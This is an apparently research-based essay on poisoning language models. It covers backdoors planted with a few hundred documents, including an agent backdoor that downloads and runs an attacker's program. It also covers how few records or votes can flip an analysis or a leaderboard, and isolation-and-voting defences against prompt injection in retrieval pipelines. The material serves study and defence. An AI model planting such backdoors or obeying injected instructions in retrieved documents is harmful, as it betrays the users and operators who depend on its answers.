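Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the network's coefficients). At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well, and at the two smallest sizes they also tried half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three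 times. These documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every size. The table shows how small a share of the training data the 250 documents made up.

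| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A second set of experiments more directly separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data in which between 0.1% and 5% of examples were poisoned. The trigger in these experiments made the model switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, rather than their share. The amount of clean text used beforehand made no difference. Copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text all learned the backdoor within four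 batches of poison.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report took this work to undermine the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. But 250 is not always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model, and none of its 161 runs produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number needed therefore varies with the behaviour, the model and the training method, though in both studies the number mattered more than the poisoned share of the data.

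Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and their largest model is small by current standards. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

### Fine-tuning and later clean training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught a model with eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

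For these GPT-3.5 runs they fitted a formula to the success rate, with k poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ).

According to this formula, making the dataset 100 times as large raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their data equally well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

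Clean data weakens a backdoor if it comes after the poisoned data. The language switch faded slowly when the 6.9-billion-parameter model was then trained only on clean text. In the fine-tuning experiments, 100,000 clean examples after the last poisoned one brought the success rate close to zero. Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched language less than 30% of the time. However, a defender has to know which behaviour to correct before choosing such examples. A pipeline that shuffles all its data gets little benefit from later clean data, because poisoned records keep appearing until near the end of training.

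### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Developers usually control the later stages of training much more closely than the web text used at the start. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether clean later stages would remove a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer, using only clean data for the fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

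The test used about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, with 32 samples drawn from the finished agent for each. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the 32 samples contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

| Parameters | Prompts with the command in at least one of 32 samples | Share of all samples with the command |
|---|---|---|
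| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |

The first measure can make a rare behaviour look common. An agent that issued the command in 2% of samples, independently each time, would still score 48%. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

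These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the any-of-32 rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, but the experiment did not test whether more clean text would have diluted it.

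The attack also used far more poison than the gibberish backdoor, with about 500,000 poisoned documents at 0.1%. In single runs with only 250 poisoned documents, the agents never issued the command at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 in 100 billion tokens, the largest model issued it on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string.

Hu and colleagues also planted 50,000 documents in datasets of three sizes, each matched to a model. The success rates with the rare string were 0.6% for 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for 40 billion and 0.8% for 100 billion. With only one run at each size, these results are too erratic to show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the dataset matters more for this behaviour. The command was a fixed piece of text, so the experiments don't show whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to the situation.

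### The majority that matters

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant because honest documents generally don't contain the trigger. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in 250 poisoned documents and in no honest ones. The poisoned documents are then the only training examples that contain the phrase, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. A model flexible enough to treat the phrase as a special case can fit these 250 documents without fitting the others any worse. Adding honest documents without the phrase lowers the overall contamination fraction but provides no evidence about what should follow the phrase.

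A larger training set dilutes the poison if honest documents also contain the trigger. If a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 documents, a dataset of 100 million has about 10,000 honest examples of it, and 250 poisoned ones make up only 2.4% of the documents containing the phrase. An attacker can avoid this dilution by choosing a rarer trigger. Someone who adds fake votes to an average can't avoid it, because every vote affects the same number.

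Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved an extreme version of this for linear models with a ridge penalty. Suppose one feature, such as a pixel in the corner of an image, is zero in all the clean data. One poisoned record with a large enough value in that feature can plant a backdoor without changing the model's predictions on clean inputs. The value needed depends on the penalty but not on the number of clean records. If the clean data vary in the direction the attacker uses, the value that their proof requires grows with the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset can be safer if inputs are capped.

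Real data usually lie between these cases. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) showed that a trigger of a given size damages penalised linear models most when it points in the direction where the clean data vary least. They saw the same pattern in an image network.

Clean data can even help the attacker hide the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, the model learned from the clean examples to misbehave only when the trigger was present. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor became easy to detect.

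Testing on ordinary inputs is unlikely to find a backdoor. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including even one. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived a similar result for a single artificial neuron. If π is the poisoned share of one class, accuracy on clean inputs changes only on the order of π², and π² is one in a million when π is 0.1%.

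In this model, an attacker with a smaller share of poison needs a stronger trigger. If the share falls to one hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be ten times as strong when the features are fixed, but only about three times as strong when they are learned. This fits the observation that larger training sets dilute poison only weakly in modern networks, but it does not predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough at any training set size.

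### What penalties can do

A ridge penalty does oppose a backdoor, but whether it makes a larger dataset safer depends on how the analyst sets it. Suppose k poisoned records share a trigger that no honest record contains, and the attacker wants the trigger to raise the model's score by r. If the trigger has its own coefficient b and the other coefficients stay fixed, the ridge formula for a single feature gives

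b = r × k/(k + Λ).

Here Λ is the penalty strength measured against the total squared error. The number of honest records doesn't appear in the formula. If the software minimises the average error plus λb² instead, then Λ = nλ, and the penalty grows with the dataset. The table shows how much of the desired effect an attacker achieves with 250 poisoned records.

| Records in the dataset | Λ fixed at 100 | λ fixed at 0.0001 |
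|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 71% | 96% |
| 1 million | 71% | 71% |
| 10 million | 71% | 20% |
| 100 million | 71% | 2.4% |

The last column does show dilution, but a penalty that cuts the effect of 250 poisoned records to 2.4% does the same to any genuine pattern that appears in only 250 records, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. Larger samples also need less regularisation, so analysts tend to reduce λ as a dataset grows, which removes much of the protection.

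Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derived a formula of the same form for a cluster of near-identical poisoned records, using a model that is exact for extremely wide networks. Clean records unlike the cluster have no direct effect on the result, so only the regularisation penalty limits the poison's effect.

Direct tests of penalties against backdoors have given mixed results. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) found that a stronger ridge penalty shrinks the trigger's effect on the score, but that the share of poisoned data has a much larger influence. In realistic settings with about 1% poison, a stronger penalty tended to make the attack succeed more often. This can happen because success depends only on which side of zero the score falls. A penalty also reduces the random variation in scores, and if that variation shrinks faster than the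 trigger's effect, more triggered inputs end up on the attacker's side.

Granziol tested a different penalty, on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. In image networks, the penalty made backdoors less successful but always lowered accuracy on clean test images. Random cropping and flipping of the training images did not stop the attack on their own, but adding them to the penalty worked better than the penalty alone. Cropping and flipping are milder changes than mixup and CutMix, which weakened backdoors in earlier tests.

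There is less evidence about language models. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, much as a ridge penalty would. Hu and colleagues used it throughout the initial training, but the backdoors still formed. They tested only one common strength, so the experiment does not show how well a stronger setting would work or what its drawbacks would be.

### The cost of outvoting 250 documents

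Partition voting, in which each document can affect only one model's vote, benefits from more data. If each model still trains on the same number of documents, a dataset ten times as large allows ten times as many models, and the vote can withstand about ten times as many planted documents. The Lethal Dose Conjecture describes the same growth in tolerance for the best possible defences.

Certifying a language model this way would still leave each shard's model with little training data. The figures here are calculations, not results from a tested system. Each inserted document can narrow the lead by two votes, so withstanding 250 documents takes a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 shards. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 shards leaves about 0.5 billion for each model.

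At 20 tokens per parameter, each model's share of the data is enough to train about 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model the full dataset could train. All 501 small models would also have to agree on every certified token.

More shards would allow some disagreement among the models. With 2,000 shards, a vote of 1,251 to 749 would be enough, but each model would train on only 130 million tokens.

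A certificate against the roughly 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would need more than a million shards. Each shard would hold fewer than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

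## How few records does a finished analysis depend on?

Partition voting protects a pipeline only if its operators build it in from the start. After an analysis is finished, an auditor can instead keep the ordinary estimator and work out how few records someone would have to remove to reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a pipeline acts when the mean of its records is above 16, and the records are the nine numbers used earlier: 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22. Their mean is 17. Removing the 22 lowers the mean to 16.4, and removing the 20 as well lowers it to 15.9, so the decision depends on two records.

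The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of records that must be replaced with arbitrary values to move an estimate without limit, and it is 1/9 for the mean of any nine numbers. An auditor only removes records and looks for a particular change. If the pipeline acted on any mean above 10, no removal could reverse the decision, because every record is above 10. A least-squares fit can therefore pass an audit even though one planted record could have ruined it.

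If an audit proves that removing any k or fewer records would not reverse the conclusion, then an attacker cannot have reversed it by adding up to k records. The proof does not cover genuine records that an attacker deleted or overwrote, or records that arrive after the audit.

### Weights, scores and a refit

Checking every possible set is hopeless even for small datasets. There are about a billion ways to remove four records from 400, so an analysis that takes one second would have to run for 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replaced the search with an approximation:

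1. Give every record a weight. A weight of 1 keeps the record and a weight of 0 removes it.
2. For each record, calculate how fast the result changes as its weight moves away from 1. This rate is the record's influence score.
3. Sort the records by score.
4. Remove records from the top of the list until their scores add up to the change that would reverse the conclusion.
5. Repeat the analysis without those records to see whether the conclusion really does reverse.

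The scores come from the condition that defines the fit. Training stops at the coefficients θ for which the weighted gradients of all the records cancel:

Σᵢwᵢgᵢ(θ) = 0.

Raising one record's weight slightly increases its gradient's contribution to the sum, and the coefficients must shift to cancel the increase. Calculus gives the size of this shift from the existing fit, so the model doesn't have to be refitted for each record. For an average, the score of record i is (xᵢ − mean)/n. For a regression with one feature, it is xᵢrᵢ/Σx², where rᵢ is the residual, so the most influential records have both a large feature value and a large residual.

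In the example of nine numbers, the scores of 22, 20 and 19 are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.22. Subtracting the first two scores from 17 gives 16.1, so under the approximation a third removal seems necessary, although two are enough. The error arises because the approximation leaves out the increase in each remaining record's weight as others are removed. This error is usually small when the removed share is small. For this reason, *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the same audit to gene-expression data, recommends trusting the approximation mainly for small sets.

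### Microcredit, Medicaid and cash transfers

Broderick and her co-authors audited seven randomised trials of microcredit, small loans to people whom banks seldom serve. Each analysis compared the business profits of households with and without improved access to loans. The table gives the estimated effect in each country, with its standard error in brackets, and the number of households whose removal changed the result. They confirmed every change by refitting the analysis without those households.

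| Country | Estimated effect on profit | Removed to reverse the sign | Removed to get a significant effect of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
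| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

The Mexican trial was the largest, with 16,561 households, and the most fragile. Removing one household turned the estimated loss into a small gain, and removing 15 turned it into a statistically significant gain of 7.0.

None of the seven original estimates was statistically significant, so their unstable signs are not very surprising. The audit of a health insurance experiment in Oregon is harder to dismiss. The state had used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Winners reported better health on all seven measures, mostly with strong statistical evidence. Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of most of these effects by removing about 0.5% of some 22,000 people. For one measure, removing ten or eleven people made the effect statistically insignificant.

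Neither trimming nor regularisation reliably stopped results from depending on a few records. In a Mexican study of cash transfers, the original researchers had already discarded households with extremely high consumption. Removing three more households still made the effect on better-off neighbours insignificant in each of the two main survey periods. The effect on the poor households who received the money was much more robust, and reversing its sign in the last period required removing 697 records, or 6.6%. Broderick and her co-authors also tested a Bayesian model that combined the seven microcredit trials, allowed for extreme profits and used prior distributions to regularise the estimates. Removing 0.21% of the records reversed the sign of the estimated effect of microcredit on positive profits.

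### Two votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each competitor i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

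1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This is a logistic regression in which each vote has a feature of +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win for each model, and a clear vote as two wins for the preferred model.

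At the fitted scores, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number. A surprising defeat therefore has the most influence. If a model loses to an opponent it had a 95% chance of beating, removing that vote lowers its expected wins by 0.95 but leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its score has to rise. Removing a defeat by an equal opponent lowers its expected wins by only 0.5.

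Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted the audit to such leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. To test whether removing a few votes would change which models are in the top k, their software pairs each of those models with each model outside the top k and starts with the pair whose scores are closest. It calculates every vote's influence on the gap between the two, removes the votes that do most to keep the higher-scoring model ahead, and refits the whole ranking. It stops when one pair changes places. On about 50,000 votes, the test took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

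Removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a public Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked far below it. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to predict which answer a typical user would have preferred, and it picked the GPT-4 answer each time. The two voters may have been careless or had unusual tastes, and nothing suggests that they were attackers. The table shows how many records had to be removed to change first place in this and other rankings.

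| Ranking | Who judged | Records removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| US professional basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Site users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Site users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Site users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
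| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was much more robust than the others. It consists of 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones in areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the expert judges explain the difference. The judges can't fully explain it, because MT-bench was also more robust than every crowdsourced ranking when a language model judged the answers. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the leader may have had no close rival.

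Close rivals make the top rank easier to change. When Huang and colleagues deleted every Chatbot Arena contest involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two. Deleting the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63. The basketball result also suggests this, because match results don't depend on anyone's taste but the best teams are close in strength.

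Random data loss is much less harmful than targeted removal. Removing a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. In every other ranking, the leader stayed on top in all 100 trials.

An attacker would normally add votes rather than remove them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank. Because all the scores are linked, an attacker can also move the target model up or down by voting on contests between other models.

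### When an audit finds nothing

If rerunning an analysis without certain records reverses its conclusion, the conclusion depends on those records, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the rerun. If the approximation finds no small set of records with this effect, one may still exist.

Planted leverage points are especially easy to miss. In the earlier one-feature example, 100 clean records had x = 1 and y = 2, and a planted record with x = 1,000 and y = 50,000 pulled the slope from 2 to 50. The fitted line passes so close to the planted record that the record's residual is only 4.8. Its influence score is therefore 0.005, although removing it would lower the slope by 48.

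An auditor who refits without the highest-scoring record, whatever the predicted change, will still catch this record. If the attacker plants two identical copies, removing either one leaves the slope at 50 because the other keeps the fitted line where it is. Statisticians call this masking, and it means the auditor has to remove both copies at once.

Masking also occurs in data that nobody has tampered with. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) estimated how zoning land for large plots affected house values in 506 districts of Greater Boston, allowing for crime rates. A stepwise audit, which removes the most influential record, recalculates the scores and repeats, had to remove 90% of the districts to eliminate the effect. Removing the 27% that had any such zoning, all of which had low crime rates, was enough. The stepwise audit overlooked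 these districts because each one had little influence while the others remained.

Published studies have mistaken the approximation's output for a proven minimum. One study of imprisonment in the American South reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that removing less than 6% was enough. Another study, of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, put the minimum at 5%, but Freund and Hopkins found that removing about 3% was enough.

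### Proving a minimum

To show that no small set of records can reverse a conclusion, an auditor needs a proved lower limit on the number of removals required. Moitra and Rohatgi gave the first practical method. They allow records to be partly removed, which can't make the conclusion harder to reverse, so a lower limit for partial removals also holds for whole records. They then divide the possible fits into regions in which no residual changes sign. In each region they bound the answer by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ for n records and d features, which restricted their experiments to two or three features.

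They ran the method on all 156 ordered pairs of features in the Boston data. For 116 of them, the proved minimum was within a factor of two of the smallest set they found. Some conclusions depended on fewer than ten districts, while others held after more than half were removed. In the zoning example, the proved minimum was 8% of the records, and they knew that 27% was enough.

Moitra and Rohatgi also proved that the running time of any exact method must grow steeply with the number of features if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, is true. OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The theorem therefore no longer rules out a much faster exact audit, but the refutation does not provide one.

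For a comparison of two groups, the exact answer is easy to compute. Suppose the treated group has the higher average and an auditor may remove k records. If a of them come from the treated group, removing its a highest values and the other group's k − a lowest values shrinks the gap most. There are only k + 1 ways to divide the removals, so software can try them all. Freund and Hopkins found exact answers for the seven microcredit trials with a method for this case that can handle millions of records. In several trials, they needed to remove fewer records than the approximation had suggested.

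For other regressions, they used a commercial branch-and-bound optimiser, which works like the exact solver for trimmed regression. On a laptop, it could search for influential sets in datasets of about 10,000 records with 10 to 100 features. But with more than two or three features, it often couldn't prove a useful minimum size for those sets.

*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) removed much of this restriction. Its algorithms split the effect of a removal into the sum of the influence scores, which sorting can maximise, and the remainder that the approximation leaves out. They then compare every pair of records to calculate an upper limit on that remainder. One of the two algorithms makes special allowance for categories such as region or household size, because removing every record in a category can leave a regression without a unique solution.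 The program can handle about 30,000 records and 1,000 features on one processor core, limited mainly by memory.

The resulting limits hold for any dataset, but they are close to the true minimum only when the data are reasonably well behaved. The table compares some of these limits with the smallest sets that earlier methods found.

| Result whose sign the audit tests | Records | Proved minimum | Smallest set found |
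|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships and reported growth | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers, better-off neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Medicaid, self-rated health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |
| Medicaid, days without health limitations | 21,881 | 21 | 72 |

In the last row, the smallest number of removals that would reverse the sign is between 21 and 72. If an attacker had added up to 20 records to that file, those records could not be why the estimated effect is positive. This guarantee would not hold if the attacker had added 72.

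### Changing labels to alter one prediction

A similar question arises for a single prediction, such as whether a bank approves one loan. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest training labels an attacker would have to change so that a linear classifier could fit all the altered labels and also give the attacker's chosen answer. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds on it.

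The lower limit comes from dividing the training data into small parts, finding the exact minimum for each part and adding up the results. A classifier that fits all the altered labels also fits those in each part, so the full number can't be smaller than this sum. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the target case with the desired label, training a classifier and counting the original labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the data agree with the classifier.

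Gupta and colleagues ran the method on 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training records. In one of them, changing two of the 1,404 labels made a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower limits were often too weak to be useful. On the largest dataset, which contains census records, the upper limit averaged 2,542 labels and the lower limit averaged 87. The lower limit was zero for most test cases but above 500 for 5% of them.

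Even a high lower limit does not certify a classifier trained in the usual way. The definition requires a perfect fit to the altered labels, but ordinary training tolerates some errors, so an attacker may be able to change a prediction by altering fewer labels than the proved minimum.

### Is a small effect bound to look fragile?

A sceptic could object that these audits mostly detect small effects. If a treatment raises average income slightly, removing some of the people who gained most will reverse the result, even if the effect is real and every record is correct.

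Broderick and her co-authors agree with much of this. They show that fragility depends mainly on the ratio of the effect to the noise. For an average, the noise is the standard deviation of the records. When the influence scores follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1% of records moves the result by about 0.027 times the noise. An effect smaller than that will fail the audit at 1%, even if the model is exactly right and the data contain no outliers. They therefore advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

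They argue that the audit shows something a standard error does not. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, but the effect of removing a fixed share of the records does not. With a million records, an average of 0.01 standard deviations is ten standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence against chance. Yet removing about 3,300 well-chosen records, or 0.33%, would bring the average to zero.

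Such a selective loss of data is unlikely for most scientific purposes, as the random removals from Chatbot Arena illustrate. But poisoned records are not a random sample, and a genuine effect can be hard to distinguish from a planted one. If 5,000 of the million records could be fake, an auditor can't tell from the data alone whether the effect would remain without them.

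## How can one document's effect on a language model's answer be limited?

An auditor can calculate one record's effect on a regression because each record adds its own term to the total that the software minimises. When a language model reads many documents at once, their contributions to its answer are not separate in this way. Many pipelines now use language models to read a batch of reviews, résumés or web pages and extract a fact, give a score or write a summary. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool first picks the documents that best match a question, often ten or twenty, and the model bases its answer on them. AI search summaries generally work this way.

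### Why joint reading has no limit

The simplest RAG pipeline joins the question and all the documents into one text. The model gets instructions and data in the same form, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a malicious review of one toaster could change what the model writes about every other toaster, whatever the other reviews contain.

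When a language model reads n documents together, one poisoned document can be enough to control the answer, so the breakdown point of this step is no better than the mean's 1/n. Joint reading can be worse than scoring each document separately and averaging the capped scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, one document among 100 could move a jointly produced score from 0 to 10, but it could move the mean of separate scores by at most 0.1.

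Xiang, Wu and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). When one of ten retrieved passages contained a hostile instruction, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 66% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

False statements in a document can mislead a model even if the document contains no instructions. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust*, altered facts in the passages given to a model with eight billion parameters. The model was misled 0.4% of the time with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

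### One document, one number

A pipeline can restore a limit by keeping the documents apart:

1. Give the model one document at a time, in a fresh call that contains nothing from the others.
2. Use ordinary code to reject any output that is not in a fixed form, such as a number from 0 to 10, a label from a list or a set of keywords.
3. Combine the outputs with a rule whose worst case is known, such as a median, a majority vote or a minimum count.

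A hostile document may take complete control of the model call that reads it, but it still contributes only one number. The rule for combining the numbers limits the document's effect, so the limit does not depend on the model's judgement. Voting over shards works for the same reason. Each call must return a number because free text could carry an instruction into the next model that reads it.

Suppose a pipeline uses a model to score 101 customer reviews for satisfaction. When all the reviews are honest, 8 score 3, 12 score 4, 20 score 5, 28 score 6, 20 score 7 and 13 score 8. An attacker then replaces the five reviews that most hinder the attacker's goal.

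| Method | All honest | Five hostile, pushing up | Five hostile, pushing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | About 6 | Up to 10 | Down to 0 |
| Mean of separate scores | 5.78 | 6.13 | 5.39 |
| Median of separate scores | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the pipeline recommends products that score above 6, the five hostile reviews can change a decision based on the mean but not one based on the median. The attacker would have to replace 11 reviews to move the median at all.

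Most of the protection comes from isolation and the fixed range, which together stop five reviews from moving even the mean by more than 0.5. The median can move further than the mean when reviews are split. If 51 honest reviews scored 2 and 50 scored 9, a single hostile review could move the median from 2 to 9, but the mean by less than 0.1. Software can check for this before it acts by sorting the scores and reading those k places to either side of the middle.

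### RobustRAG

Xiang and colleagues introduced isolation and aggregation to RAG with RobustRAG, the first defence to offer a certificate against hostile retrieved passages. For multiple-choice questions, the model answers from each passage separately, and RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Each hostile passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest one out of the top ten, so with k hostile passages, 10 − k honest votes remain. If the winner leads by more than k among those, the hostile votes can't change the result. For example, with one hostile passage, a 5 to 3 split among the nine honest votes, with one abstention, is enough. Whoever runs the pipeline can't tell which votes are honest, so the winner needs a lead of more than 2k among all ten, as in voting over shards.

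Voting fails on open questions because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in three answers or in a fifth of the answers for which the model found relevant information, whichever is fewer.

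If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is two, so one hostile passage can't introduce a word of its own. It can only affect whether a word found in exactly one honest answer is kept. To compute the certificate, the software runs the model on every combination of these borderline words and takes the worst result. It doesn't attempt this with more than 15 words, since 15 already make 32,768 combinations.

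Another version of RobustRAG adds up the probabilities that the separate calls assign to each possible next token. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so k hostile passages can narrow the gap between two tokens' totals by at most k. This version keeps more detail in long answers.

The table gives results for the keyword version with the Llama 2 model, except that the multiple-choice row uses voting. Each task had 100 questions, and both the attacks and the certificates involved one hostile passage out of ten.

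| Accuracy | News, multiple choice | News, short answers | Natural Questions, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 79% | 61% | 57% |
| No defence, hostile instruction | – | 1% | 2% |
| RobustRAG, no attack | 78% | 64% | 56% |
| RobustRAG, hostile instruction | – | 64% | 55% |
| RobustRAG, certified | 69% | 34% | 31% |

Across both small models and both versions, certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple choice, 31–38% on short news answers and 26–36% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. On short news answers, accuracy was 64% under the attack, but only 34% was certified. For the other 30 points, nobody has proved the answers safe or found an attack that changes them.

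Xiang and colleagues calculated these certificates from clean passages and known correct answers, so the percentages measure performance on a test set, and an operator cannot use them to identify which live answers are safe. Certified accuracy fell as the number of hostile passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were hostile.

### Filtering documents before a joint reading

Reducing ten documents to a few keywords discards a lot of information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers generated from each document separately only to decide which documents to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and the language model reads those documents together.

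The table shows their results with GPT-4o-mini when one of ten documents contained a hostile instruction. News questions are scored by accuracy and biographies by another model's rating out of 100.

| Task | Method | No attack | Top document hostile | Tenth document hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
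| Biographies | No defence | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The joint reading at the end explains the better biographies, but it also makes the guarantee more fragile, because any hostile document that survives the filter can again have unlimited influence on the answer. If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the filter keeps exactly the honest documents as long as they are the majority. With an imperfect checker, the theorem holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, and the chance that the filter keeps a hostile one shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows.

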